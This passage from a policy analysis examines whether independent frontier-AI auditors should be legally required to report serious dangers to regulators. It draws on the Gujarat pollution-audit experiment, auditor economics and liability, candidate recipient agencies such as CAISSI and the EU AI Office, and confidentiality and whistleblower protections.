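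The nearest existing model is internal audit, a team that checks a company's own controls and reports to its board. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) explain in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that such a team is meant to have unrestricted access to internal information, which would let it examine a developer more continuously than most outsiders can. They warn that in-house teams may be less independent, and discuss combining an internal head of audit with outside specialists. Such a team could learn of the engineer's faulty monitor the week it failed and press for a repair without anyone fearing a report to government.

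A developer might then hire its usual evaluator as one of those outside specialists and argue that everything the evaluator saw was internal advice. The statute would need to bar a firm from doing both jobs for the same developer, and require a firm that moves from advising to auditing to disclose any reportable danger that still exists when it starts the audit.

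## What would the duty do to the market for AI audits?

A reporting duty on every AI auditor would stop developers from choosing an auditor because it promises to keep quiet. It would also give them a new reason to choose one that finds very little. A trial of pollution audits in India suggests that sending audit reports to a regulator achieves little if the client picks and pays the auditor and nobody checks the work. The duty could also drive audit firms out of a market that already has too few, mainly by exposing them to lawsuits.

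### An auditor with six clients

An audit firm with six clients that pay equal fees would lose about 17 percent of its revenue if one left. Brundage and colleagues note that other fields typically treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it provides 10 or 15 percent of the auditor's fees. The firm would need at least seven equal clients to get below 15 percent and at least eleven to get below 10 percent. Few companies develop frontier models, so the limit for AI may have to be higher unless auditors also take on other work.

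Other work for the same client makes the problem worse. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so Andersen could have lost more than twice its audit fee by upsetting Enron.

Suppose the firm with six clients publicly promises to report serious dangers to the regulator, although no law requires it, while a rival promises to keep its findings confidential. A developer with something to hide would hire the rival. Other developers might too, because the rival charges no more and any developer could have serious problems later. The first time the firm kept its promise, it could lose the client it reported and some of the other five.

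A law that binds every auditor removes the advantage of a rival that wouldn't report. A developer that dismissed its auditor for reporting would have to hire another with the same duty, which might well find the same problem. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), by Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN, similarly argues that audit rules in general protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Sullivan's firm would presumably benefit from such rules, but the reasoning holds for any careful auditor.

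An auditor might still break the law to keep a client. If the regulator revokes the licence of any auditor it catches staying silent, an auditor that stays silent risks losing all six clients, while one that reports risks losing only the client it reports. If a client always leaves after a report and the auditor cares only about money, the auditor will report when it thinks the chance of getting caught is above 1 in 6. If only half of clients leave, because any new auditor would have the same duty, a chance above 1 in 12 is enough.

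In general, the threshold is the chance that the client leaves, divided by the auditor's number of clients. If an auditor has only one client, and that client is sure to leave after a report, reporting would lose the auditor all its business, so the threat to its licence hardly matters. This is a good reason to limit how much an auditor may depend on any one developer.

### Hiring an auditor who won't look

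Today, a developer can hire the most thorough auditor available and keep the results private. Under a reporting duty, a thorough auditor is more likely to find something it must report, so a developer that fears the regulator would prefer a less thorough one. Auditors that now compete on discretion might start competing by offering superficial audits. Audits could become less thorough even if the developer's staff answered every question candidly, because auditors would ask fewer questions.

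The developer could also narrow the audit's scope. If the contract excluded models that only employees use, the auditor would never discover that nobody was monitoring the newest one. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that customers may mistake a favourable report on a narrow scope for a broader endorsement. She complains that the White House accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor or what independence requires, so two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would probably win business if the accord required qualified auditors. But the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, similarly warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people.

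Another way to avoid the duty would be to call the audit something else, such as an advisory review. The law should therefore apply to any outside firm that checks a developer's safety using non-public information, whatever the contract calls the work. The only exception would be an adviser that the developer had openly named as confidential.

A developer might also ask several auditors, before hiring any of them, how they would treat a fault it already knows about. American securities rules similarly require a listed company that changes auditors to disclose whether it consulted the new one beforehand about how to account for a particular transaction or what opinion it might give. An AI law could require the new auditor to tell the regulator about any such conversation.

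### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996, the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat introduced yearly audits for factories with high pollution potential. Auditors visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons and measured its pollution. They sent their report to the plant and also to the state's pollution regulator, as the stronger proposals for AI would require, but the plant chose and paid the auditor.

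The rules for auditors were strict. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But plants paid an average of only about 24,000 rupees ($480 at the time) for an audit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) estimates that this was well below the cost of taking the measurements, so auditors were probably inventing some of them. The regulator trusted the reports so little that its reviews were mostly a formality.

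Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, most of them textile factories. A random 233 plants had reformed audits in 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 stayed under the ordinary system. The reform had four parts:

- **Assignment:** The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
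- **Payment:** A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- **Checking:** Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Bonuses:** In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

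Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at some plants under the ordinary system. False reporting was clearest for particulate matter, an air pollutant. Auditors in that system reported that 93 percent of plants were within the legal limit, but 59 percent of the engineers' readings were over it. The auditors' readings were also suspiciously concentrated between 75 and 100 percent of the limit.

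| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Auditors' particulate readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' particulate readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

The reform made false reports of compliance about 80 percent less likely. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the reformed one, so the improvement didn't come only from attracting more honest firms.

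Plants with reformed audits also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower, about a fifth of the typical spread between readings. The drop was mainly in water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed.

The regulator's behaviour probably explains this pattern, because it gave the dirtiest plants the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened to close the plant or ordered its power cut off in fewer than 10 percent of cases when a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in over 70 percent when a reading was more than ten times the limit.

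Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the reform's cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300, but they caution that these figures depend on strong assumptions.

### What Gujarat implies for a reporting duty

Auditors sent their reports to the regulator under both systems, so the trial did not test a reporting duty. But the ordinary system shows what can happen when the law requires auditors to send their reports to the regulator while they still depend on their clients. If a legislature did the same for AI, officials could receive a steady supply of reassuring reports and be worse off than with none, because they might believe them.

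Duflo and colleagues introduced most of the changes together, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution under the reformed system jumped when the bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses had their own effect, though the researchers did not randomise them. A duty with heavy penalties might also have made auditors more honest without changing who paid them, provided someone checked their readings. Auditors in Gujarat already risked losing their certification, but that threat was weak when hardly anyone checked their work.

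A second AI auditor could repeat part of the first one's work. This would be easy for the filter that never ran, because another team could read the same configuration records, but much harder for the disputed biological test, where two good auditors might honestly disagree. In such a dispute, a bonus for matching the second auditor would reward guessing that auditor's conclusion. AI regulators should therefore copy the surprise checks before they copy the bonuses.

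Frontier AI auditors may behave better than Gujarat's did, because they are few and well known, and a scandal could ruin them. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation can work better in concentrated markets, but they think recent American history shows that reputation isn't enough without regulatory oversight. They also studied only two years of the reform, and they warn that over a longer period the people checking the audits might begin to collude with the auditors.

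### Who would do the audits?

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on independent safety evaluations of frontier AI. The estimate included government staff, and the UK AI Security Institute alone had more than 100 technical employees. Among nonprofit evaluators, METR had between 21 and 50 employees and Apollo Research had 15 to 20.

Opponents of the Illinois law emphasized this shortage. NetChoice (2026), a technology trade association, told lawmakers in May that the bill imposed obligations the auditing profession "cannot feasibly meet" by 2028. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) similarly argued in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the law describes a profession that doesn't exist. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) calls this objection weak, because developers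 and auditors have until 2028 to prepare and the law will encourage people to develop the skills. It also says the audit is fairly modest, since it mainly checks whether a developer follows its own framework.

The reply is mostly convincing. If ten developers each needed ten auditors for a full year, they would need 100 people, many of whom wouldn't have to be AI researchers. Security and accounting firms already do work similar to checking whether a filter ran or a monitor was on. The shortage matters more for judgements like the one about the biological test, which only a few specialists can make. Stan also reports that six companies have promised to hire auditors by the end of December 2026, which leaves less time to prepare than the 2028 date suggests.

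A reporting duty would worsen the shortage of auditors only if it made firms turn down audits. Some firms probably would, especially those whose research depends on developers' trust and who might prefer to advise them confidentially. A firm that advised a developer would then be unavailable to audit it.

A shortage of auditors also makes them more independent while it lasts. If every qualified firm is fully booked, a developer that dismisses its auditor may struggle to replace it, and the auditor can soon find another client. The calculation with six clients would then overstate the pressure to stay silent.

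### Liability, insurance and fees

Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors usually have far less money than developers and may face liability grossly disproportionate to their fees. Auditors might therefore decline to examine the riskiest systems, where independent checks would be most valuable. A duty to report could increase their liability, because the victims of an accident might sue the auditor for failing to warn the authorities.

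According to Gadget Review's *America’s Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*, the trade group Chamber of Progress called the Illinois audits "all liability and no standards". That complaint would be stronger against a reporting duty with a vague trigger, because a court could decide years later that a finding had been serious enough to report.

Insurance would spread the cost, but unevenly. Suppose an insurer expects a 1 percent chance each year that an auditor will face a $100 million claim. It must charge more than $1 million a year to break even. The firm with six clients could recover that by raising each fee from $4 million to about $4.2 million. A new firm with a single $4 million client would have to spend a quarter of its revenue on insurance, and it might not find an insurer at all. Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers have begun to exclude AI-related harms.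 The duty could therefore favour large, established firms, even if smaller ones understood the models better.

A legislature could reduce this problem by capping an auditor's liability for honest misjudgements but not for deliberate silence. Brundage and colleagues caution that such protection shouldn't create a gap in which neither the auditor nor the developer is liable. The developer should therefore remain fully liable for the harm its model causes.

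The extra fees shouldn't worry large developers much. Illinois would require audits only for companies with at least $500 million in revenue, and a $4.2 million fee is less than 1 percent of that. Desai worries that expensive assurance would exclude smaller firms, which is a good reason not to extend the duty to every company that builds an AI product.

### Changing who chooses and pays

A licence gives the regulator a way to punish silent auditors, but Gujarat's certificates show that licensing achieves little without inspections. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to be accredited and checked by a body modelled on the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of American public companies. To support a reporting duty, the new body's inspectors should read a sample of audit files and look for findings the auditor decided not to report. They could also have a second firm repeat some audits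 with the same access.

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a system closer to the Gujarat reform, in which a federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, fund them from industry fees and assign them to audits. Because the fee scheme would be opt-in, the developers with the most to hide would be the least likely to join. A legislature that wanted the clearinghouse to support a reporting duty would have to make participation compulsory.

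Government control over assignments is also risky, because officials could send friendly auditors to favoured companies. The Federation itself warns that partisan influence on federal agencies is growing. Choosing auditors at random from licensed firms would limit this risk.

Random assignment would need some changes to suit AI. An auditor might take months to learn how a developer's systems work, so it should keep the assignment for several years. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for audits of this kind. The developer could also reject a firm that had a conflict of interest or poor security, but it would have to give the clearinghouse its reasons.

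Brundage and colleagues list other possible sources of funding for audits, including insurers, business customers and an industry levy, but don't recommend any one model. Insurers have a strong financial reason to want accurate audits. But an insurer whose policy pays out at most $500 million loses the same amount whether a disaster costs $1 billion or $100 billion, so it would be better suited to funding audits of ordinary accident risk than of catastrophic risk.

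Paying evaluators from a central pool would also leave much of the problem in place if nothing else changed, because some evaluators depend on developers more for access than for money. They would still have a reason to please a developer if it could choose someone else next year.

### When an auditor leaves

Illinois lets a developer choose its auditor, but the auditor must have appropriate expertise and be free from specified conflicts of interest, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). These rules alone would not stop a developer from replacing an honest auditor with a more lenient one that also met them.

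Fixed terms would help protect auditors that report dangers. Suppose the law required four-year contracts that the developer could end early only for a reason the regulator accepted. An auditor that reported a danger in the first year would keep its client for three more. The contract shouldn't be renewable, or the pressure to please the client would return in the fourth year. But if only a handful of firms were qualified, a developer could soon run out of new ones, so the law might have to let a firm return after a gap.

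The public should also learn when an auditor leaves. An American listed company must announce a change of auditor within four business days. The announcement must say whether the auditor resigned or was dismissed and describe certain recent disagreements between the auditor and the company. The company must also ask the former auditor for a letter stating whether the auditor agrees with this account, and file the letter publicly.

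A public notice can't safely describe a fault that outsiders could exploit, so AI auditors who leave should also tell the regulator why in private, as British bank auditors must. The developer might still blame a disagreement over fees, but the next auditor could check that by talking to the last one. American auditing standards already require a new auditor to question its predecessor before accepting a client, but it needs the client's permission. An AI law should drop that condition.

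## Who should receive the report, and what protects the auditor?

An auditor's report should go to a body that understands AI, can keep secrets, has power over developers and can resist political pressure. No American body has all of these qualities today. The European Union's AI Office comes closest, mainly because it can require a developer to withdraw a model. The auditor needs immunity for sending the report and should face a penalty for withholding it, whoever receives it. State AI whistleblower laws provide neither, because they cover developers' employees and not outside firms.

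### What the recipient needs

Suppose the auditor who found the filter that wasn't working phones a government office. Someone there has to understand the configuration records well enough to tell whether the auditor is right. The office has to store the report securely, because it names the product that would help someone make a biological weapon. The office also needs the power to get records from the developer and to restrict the product. The official in charge must be able to act against a company the government likes and be fair to one it dislikes.

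Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body might need hundreds of employees for its role in AI audits in a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU, as in nuclear safety. They call this a rough first estimate, and it assumes the body would do some of the most sensitive testing itself. An office that only received and checked reports would need far fewer people. A dozen good specialists could probably read everything auditors sent, because there are only a few frontier developers.

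Hiring even a dozen may be difficult. Federal pay tops out at around $250,000, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, and AI companies offer far more.

### The federal candidate

The Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) evaluates advanced models for safety and capabilities. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute and was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes its technical staff as among the strongest in Washington, but nobody in the federal government or at the developers is legally required to listen to them. The Commerce Department used export controls to block two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The centre had apparently tested one of them days earlier,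 but its evaluations seem to have had little influence on the decision.

Congress gave the centre up to $10 million for 2026. The full amount would pay 40 people at the top federal salary, with nothing left for computers. Transformer puts this year's funding at about $15 million, because the centre is also spending half of a $10 million government loan.

In June 2026, a House committee voted unanimously to write the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the proposal because nobody yet knew the right amount. The larger problem is that developers can ignore the centre, and more money wouldn't change that. The bill (House Science Committee, 2026) provides for voluntary agreements with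 them.

The Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force that oversees the September accord, is not a better choice. It has no statutory authority, as Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*.

The FRONTIER Act would fill much of this gap by letting the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model. But the decision would still belong to a department whose main mission is economic growth. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have considered moving the centre to the Department of Energy, which has national security resources, or to the departments responsible for diplomacy and war.

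### State agencies, Brussels and London

Illinois sends redacted audit reports to its emergency management agency and its Attorney General. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a developer's first violation and $3 million for later ones. The firm's summary lists no power to take a dangerous model offline. An emergency agency can take calls at any hour and coordinate a disaster response, but it probably employs few people who can judge a disputed biological test. It could afford to hire some, because the Act requires large developers to pay their share of its costs.

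Illinois and California both elect their attorney general separately from the governor, and neither attorney general answers to the White House. This makes the office a good second recipient, but a poor choice for the first report in an emergency because its lawyers enforce the law mainly through lawsuits and may take months to act.

The EU AI Office has much stronger powers. Under Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act, the Commission, acting through the AI Office, can demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model with the help of outside experts, and require the provider to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model. It can also fine a provider that refuses. The Office's staff of more than a hundred also work on research and industrial policy, so only some of them could handle an auditor's report.

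Legislators could extend Article 90 of the EU AI Act to auditors. It lets a panel of independent scientists alert the AI Office when the panel has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete and identifiable risk across the EU. However, the Act mostly covers models that companies put on the European market, so the AI Office may have no authority over a model that only employees in California use, like the one with the missing monitor.

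Transformer reports that the UK AI Security Institute has more than three times the staff of its American counterpart, and that developers' own safety documents list several vulnerabilities it found in recent OpenAI and Anthropic models but none that the American centre found. The institute has no regulatory powers, but it advises regulators and works with the country's cybersecurity agency. Parliament would have to give it the power to restrict models or pair it with a regulator that has that power.

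| Recipient | Power over developers now | Capacity | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | None; testing is voluntary | Strong but small technical staff, $10 million a year plus a loan | No authority, disputed independence |
| Illinois emergency agency and Attorney General | Penalties of up to $3 million per violation | Developers pay the agency's costs; AI expertise uncertain | Slow remedies |
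| EU AI Office | Can demand documents, evaluate and restrict models, and impose fines | More than a hundred staff, not all on safety | Limited reach over internal models |
| UK AI Security Institute | None | More than 100 technical staff | Depends on persuasion |

### How independent is CAISSI?

On 8 November 2026, the Associated Press reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), relies on two former government officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Critics worry that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others think working closer to the President could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

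The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre. It said in a statement that Trump had formally established the Super Intelligence Force, had commissioned his science and technology advisers to write a report on risks, and would ensure continued American leadership.

A White House official had given a more direct explanation a month earlier. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which summarised a report in The Information, the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the President's science policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A senior Commerce official said the Commerce Secretary had invited both men six months earlier to help manage the centre.

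This reason is plausible because the centre had little say over Mythos and Fable while it sat several layers down in the Commerce Department, and an office that decision-makers ignore can't do much with an auditor's warning. The British institute also has access to senior decision-makers, since its chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI.

Neither news report shows that anyone has changed a finding, but the centre has had an unstable year. In April, the White House removed the centre's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. Transformer says people attributed the removal partly to the administration's antipathy toward Anthropic. His replacement resigned within months, and the head of the centre's parent institute is now the acting director. In June, the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models.

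An auditor might reasonably fear that officials would overreact to a finding about Anthropic, or bury one about a company they favour. Either fear gives the auditor a reason to conclude that nothing needs reporting.

Congress could reduce the problem without moving the centre away from the people who make decisions. It could give the director a fixed term, require the centre to log each auditor's report and its reasons for acting on it or not, and require a copy to go to a second recipient that the President doesn't control. An earlier proposal, the *Great American AI Act*, would let state attorneys general opt in to receive auditors' reports, but the Commerce Secretary would still appoint the centre's director.

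### After the report arrives

If the auditor reports the dead filter, the office should acknowledge the report the same day and name the official in charge of it. The acknowledgement gives the auditor proof that it met its duty and makes it harder for the office to claim later that the report never arrived.

On Tuesday, officials order the developer to preserve its logs, and they collect the configuration records themselves. Checking this finding might take an afternoon, while checking the disputed biological test could take weeks.

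The developer then needs a chance to reply. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a June 2026 discussion draft from the U.S. House of Representatives, would give a developer seven days to answer an auditor's urgent report. The developer would have to attach the auditor's signed opinion on whether its plans were adequate, which would help officials who couldn't judge the plans themselves. But two weeks later, when the developer had to describe what it had done, it would send that description only to the auditor. The government should receive it too, because otherwise it would have the developer's plans but might never learn whether the developer carried them out.

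In the meantime, business customers can still use the model without the filter. The office should be able to impose a narrow interim measure, such as ordering the developer to block those customers' questions about dangerous biology. If the auditor turns out to be wrong, a week of blocked questions does the developer much less harm than a suspension of the whole model. The measure could lapse after 14 days unless officials renewed it, and the developer could appeal while it stayed in force.

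These steps need a law that requires someone to read the report. The discussion draft would let developers and any member of the public confidentially report critical safety incidents. The centre's director "shall" review developers' reports, but the draft says only that the director "may" review those from the public. An evaluator without a licence would apparently count as a member of the public, so its warning about an incident could go unread. The number of reports wouldn't justify leaving any unread, given that the SEC investigated every section 10A report it received in the early years.

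### Keeping the report secret

Disclosing a report could expose a developer's trade secrets or help attackers find broken safeguards. The draft deals with both risks reasonably well. It would restrict incident reports to staff who need to know, have auditors file through a secure system, and exempt their filings from federal freedom-of-information requests.

A federal exemption doesn't automatically cover copies sent to the states, though. If a state attorney general opted in to receive the report on the filter, a journalist might request it under that state's public-records law. The federal statute should therefore extend the exemption to copies held by states.

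Another clause in the draft goes too far. When a developer or evaluator gives the centre information as part of the centre's general duties, the clause bars any federal, state or local government from using that information to regulate the activity it describes. Those duties include receiving auditors' reports. Read literally, the clause could stop officials from using the report on the filter to make the developer turn the filter on. The drafters presumably wanted only to encourage voluntary sharing, since the same section directs the centre to refer matters from audits for enforcement. They should exclude auditors' reports from the clause so that officials can act on them.

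Some findings may be too sensitive for an ordinary secure inbox. Under the US Atomic Energy Act, much information about nuclear weapon design is classified no matter who produces it, so an auditor whose test gets a correct design from a model may have accidentally created a classified document. A good rule would let the auditor first send a short notice, such as "the model failed our nuclear test", without technical details. Officials with security clearances could then collect the details, which most state agencies and foreign regulators couldn't receive.

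### When several countries need to know

The developer with the dead filter probably sells the same model in Europe and Britain. If every country required its own report, the auditor might have to write to a dozen authorities in the same week, and each copy could leak. An auditor that voluntarily reported to EU regulators would also take a legal risk, because immunity under American law might not protect it in a European court.

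It would be better for the auditor to report to one lead authority, normally in the developer's home country, and for that authority to warn the others. The American and British testing bodies have already agreed to share research and model testing. A government might still withhold a warning to protect a national champion or a secret that its spies were using. The law could therefore require the lead authority to warn any country whose people faced serious danger, unless it recorded a specific security reason for not doing so. Other countries could still require the auditor to report to their own regulator if the developer had misled that regulator directly.

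### Can a confidentiality agreement forbid a report?

A private contract can't override a statute that clearly requires a report. Without such a statute, the auditor has much weaker protection. Courts in Britain and the United States sometimes refuse to enforce promises to conceal serious wrongdoing, but an auditor that relied on this wouldn't know whether a court would protect it until after the developer had sued.

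The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 already gives American auditors one useful protection. An individual who tells a government official about a trade secret in confidence, solely to report a suspected violation of law, isn't liable under trade secret law. An auditor could rely on this to report the false statement about the filter, if making that statement was illegal.

It has three gaps for this purpose. It protects individuals, so an audit firm can't be sure it qualifies. It provides immunity from trade secret claims, but the developer might sue for breach of contract instead. And it applies only to suspected violations of law, so it wouldn't help an auditor who found a dangerous model that broke no law.

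### Do whistleblower laws cover auditors?

California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 protect only some of the developer's own staff, called "covered employees", and not outside auditors. Morrison Foerster explains that the Illinois Act bars a developer from using a contract to stop a covered employee from disclosing a serious danger. But the Act also lets the developer impose confidentiality requirements on its auditor. The auditor who found the dead filter could therefore be sued for calling the Attorney General's hotline, even though an engineer who knew about it could lawfully call.

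Two federal proposals would go further. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect independent contractors as well as employees. It would cover reports of substantial and specific dangers to public safety, even if nobody has broken a law. The Great American AI Act draft would also protect contractors, but only when they reported violations of federal AI law, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Section-by-Section Summary*.

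A freelance tester who contracts directly with a developer would probably qualify under either proposal. It is less clear that an audit company would, because these laws were written with individual workers in mind. The draft's remedies include reinstatement and double back pay, which would do little for a firm that has lost a client, although the firm could perhaps claim damages.

Suppose a junior auditor wants to report the filter and a partner at her audit firm orders her to drop it. If she reports it anyway, the firm may fire her. The draft forbids AI companies to retaliate, but an audit firm may not count as an AI company. A reporting duty should therefore protect her against her own employer as well as the developer. Telling the partner in writing should normally be enough, but she should be free to go to the authority if the partner does nothing.

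The EU is ahead here. Its Whistleblower Directive, which the AI Act extends to breaches of its own rules, protects self-employed people and those who work for a company's contractors and suppliers. It also frees them from liability for breaking confidentiality if they reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach. But it does not require them to report.

### Immunity and a penalty

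Immunity without a penalty for silence creates only a right to report, because an auditor that says nothing breaks no law.

A penalty without immunity is worse for the auditor. Take the disputed biological test, which the auditor thinks has a 20 percent chance of revealing a breach. If the auditor stays silent and a court later decides that it should have reported, the regulator can fine it. If it reports and the court decides that the finding fell just short of the trigger, the usual contract exception for disclosures "required by law" doesn't apply, and the developer can sue for damages. The auditor has to choose before it knows how the court will rule.

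Immunity solves this if it depends on what the auditor honestly and reasonably believed, and not on whether the trigger was in fact met. The good-faith protection for British bank auditors in the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* works this way. For AI, the immunity should also:

- cover claims for breach of contract, misuse of trade secrets and defamation
- protect the firm as well as its staff
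- extend to answering the authority's follow-up questions
- require the developer to prove bad faith, since a small firm could go bankrupt defending a case it would have won

It shouldn't protect deliberate lies or leaks to the press.

The official summary of the Great American AI Act draft says that licensed auditors would be immune from "claims of loss from an AI model they have audited". Taken at face value, that would protect an auditor from claims by the victims of an attack, but not from a developer suing over a disclosed secret, because the developer's loss would not come from its model. A legislature should do nearly the reverse, protecting auditors from suits by the clients they report and leaving them liable to people harmed by their silence.

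The penalty for staying silent has to be large enough to change the firm's decision. Suppose the audit firm with six clients expects that reporting would lose it a client worth $4 million a year for the next three years, or $12 million in total. If it has a 1 in 5 chance of getting caught when it stays silent, the fine must exceed $60 million before reporting becomes cheaper. That is two and a half times the firm's annual revenue of $24 million. A fine of $1 million, the most that Illinois can seek from a developer for a first violation, would hardly affect the decision.

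Fines alone therefore won't work for firms of this size. The regulator should also be able to suspend the firm's licence and ban the lead auditor from the field, since she may care more about her career than about one contract. Inspections would help at least as much. If they raised the chance of getting caught from 1 in 5 to 4 in 5, the necessary fine would fall to $15 million.

The harshest penalties should be for people who knew about a reportable danger and hid it, or who deliberately avoided finding out. A careless failure, like PwC's at London Capital & Finance, deserves a fine. An auditor who examined the biological test and wrote down good reasons for thinking it didn't meet the trigger should face no penalty if that judgment turns out to be wrong. Otherwise, auditors will report every doubt to protect themselves.
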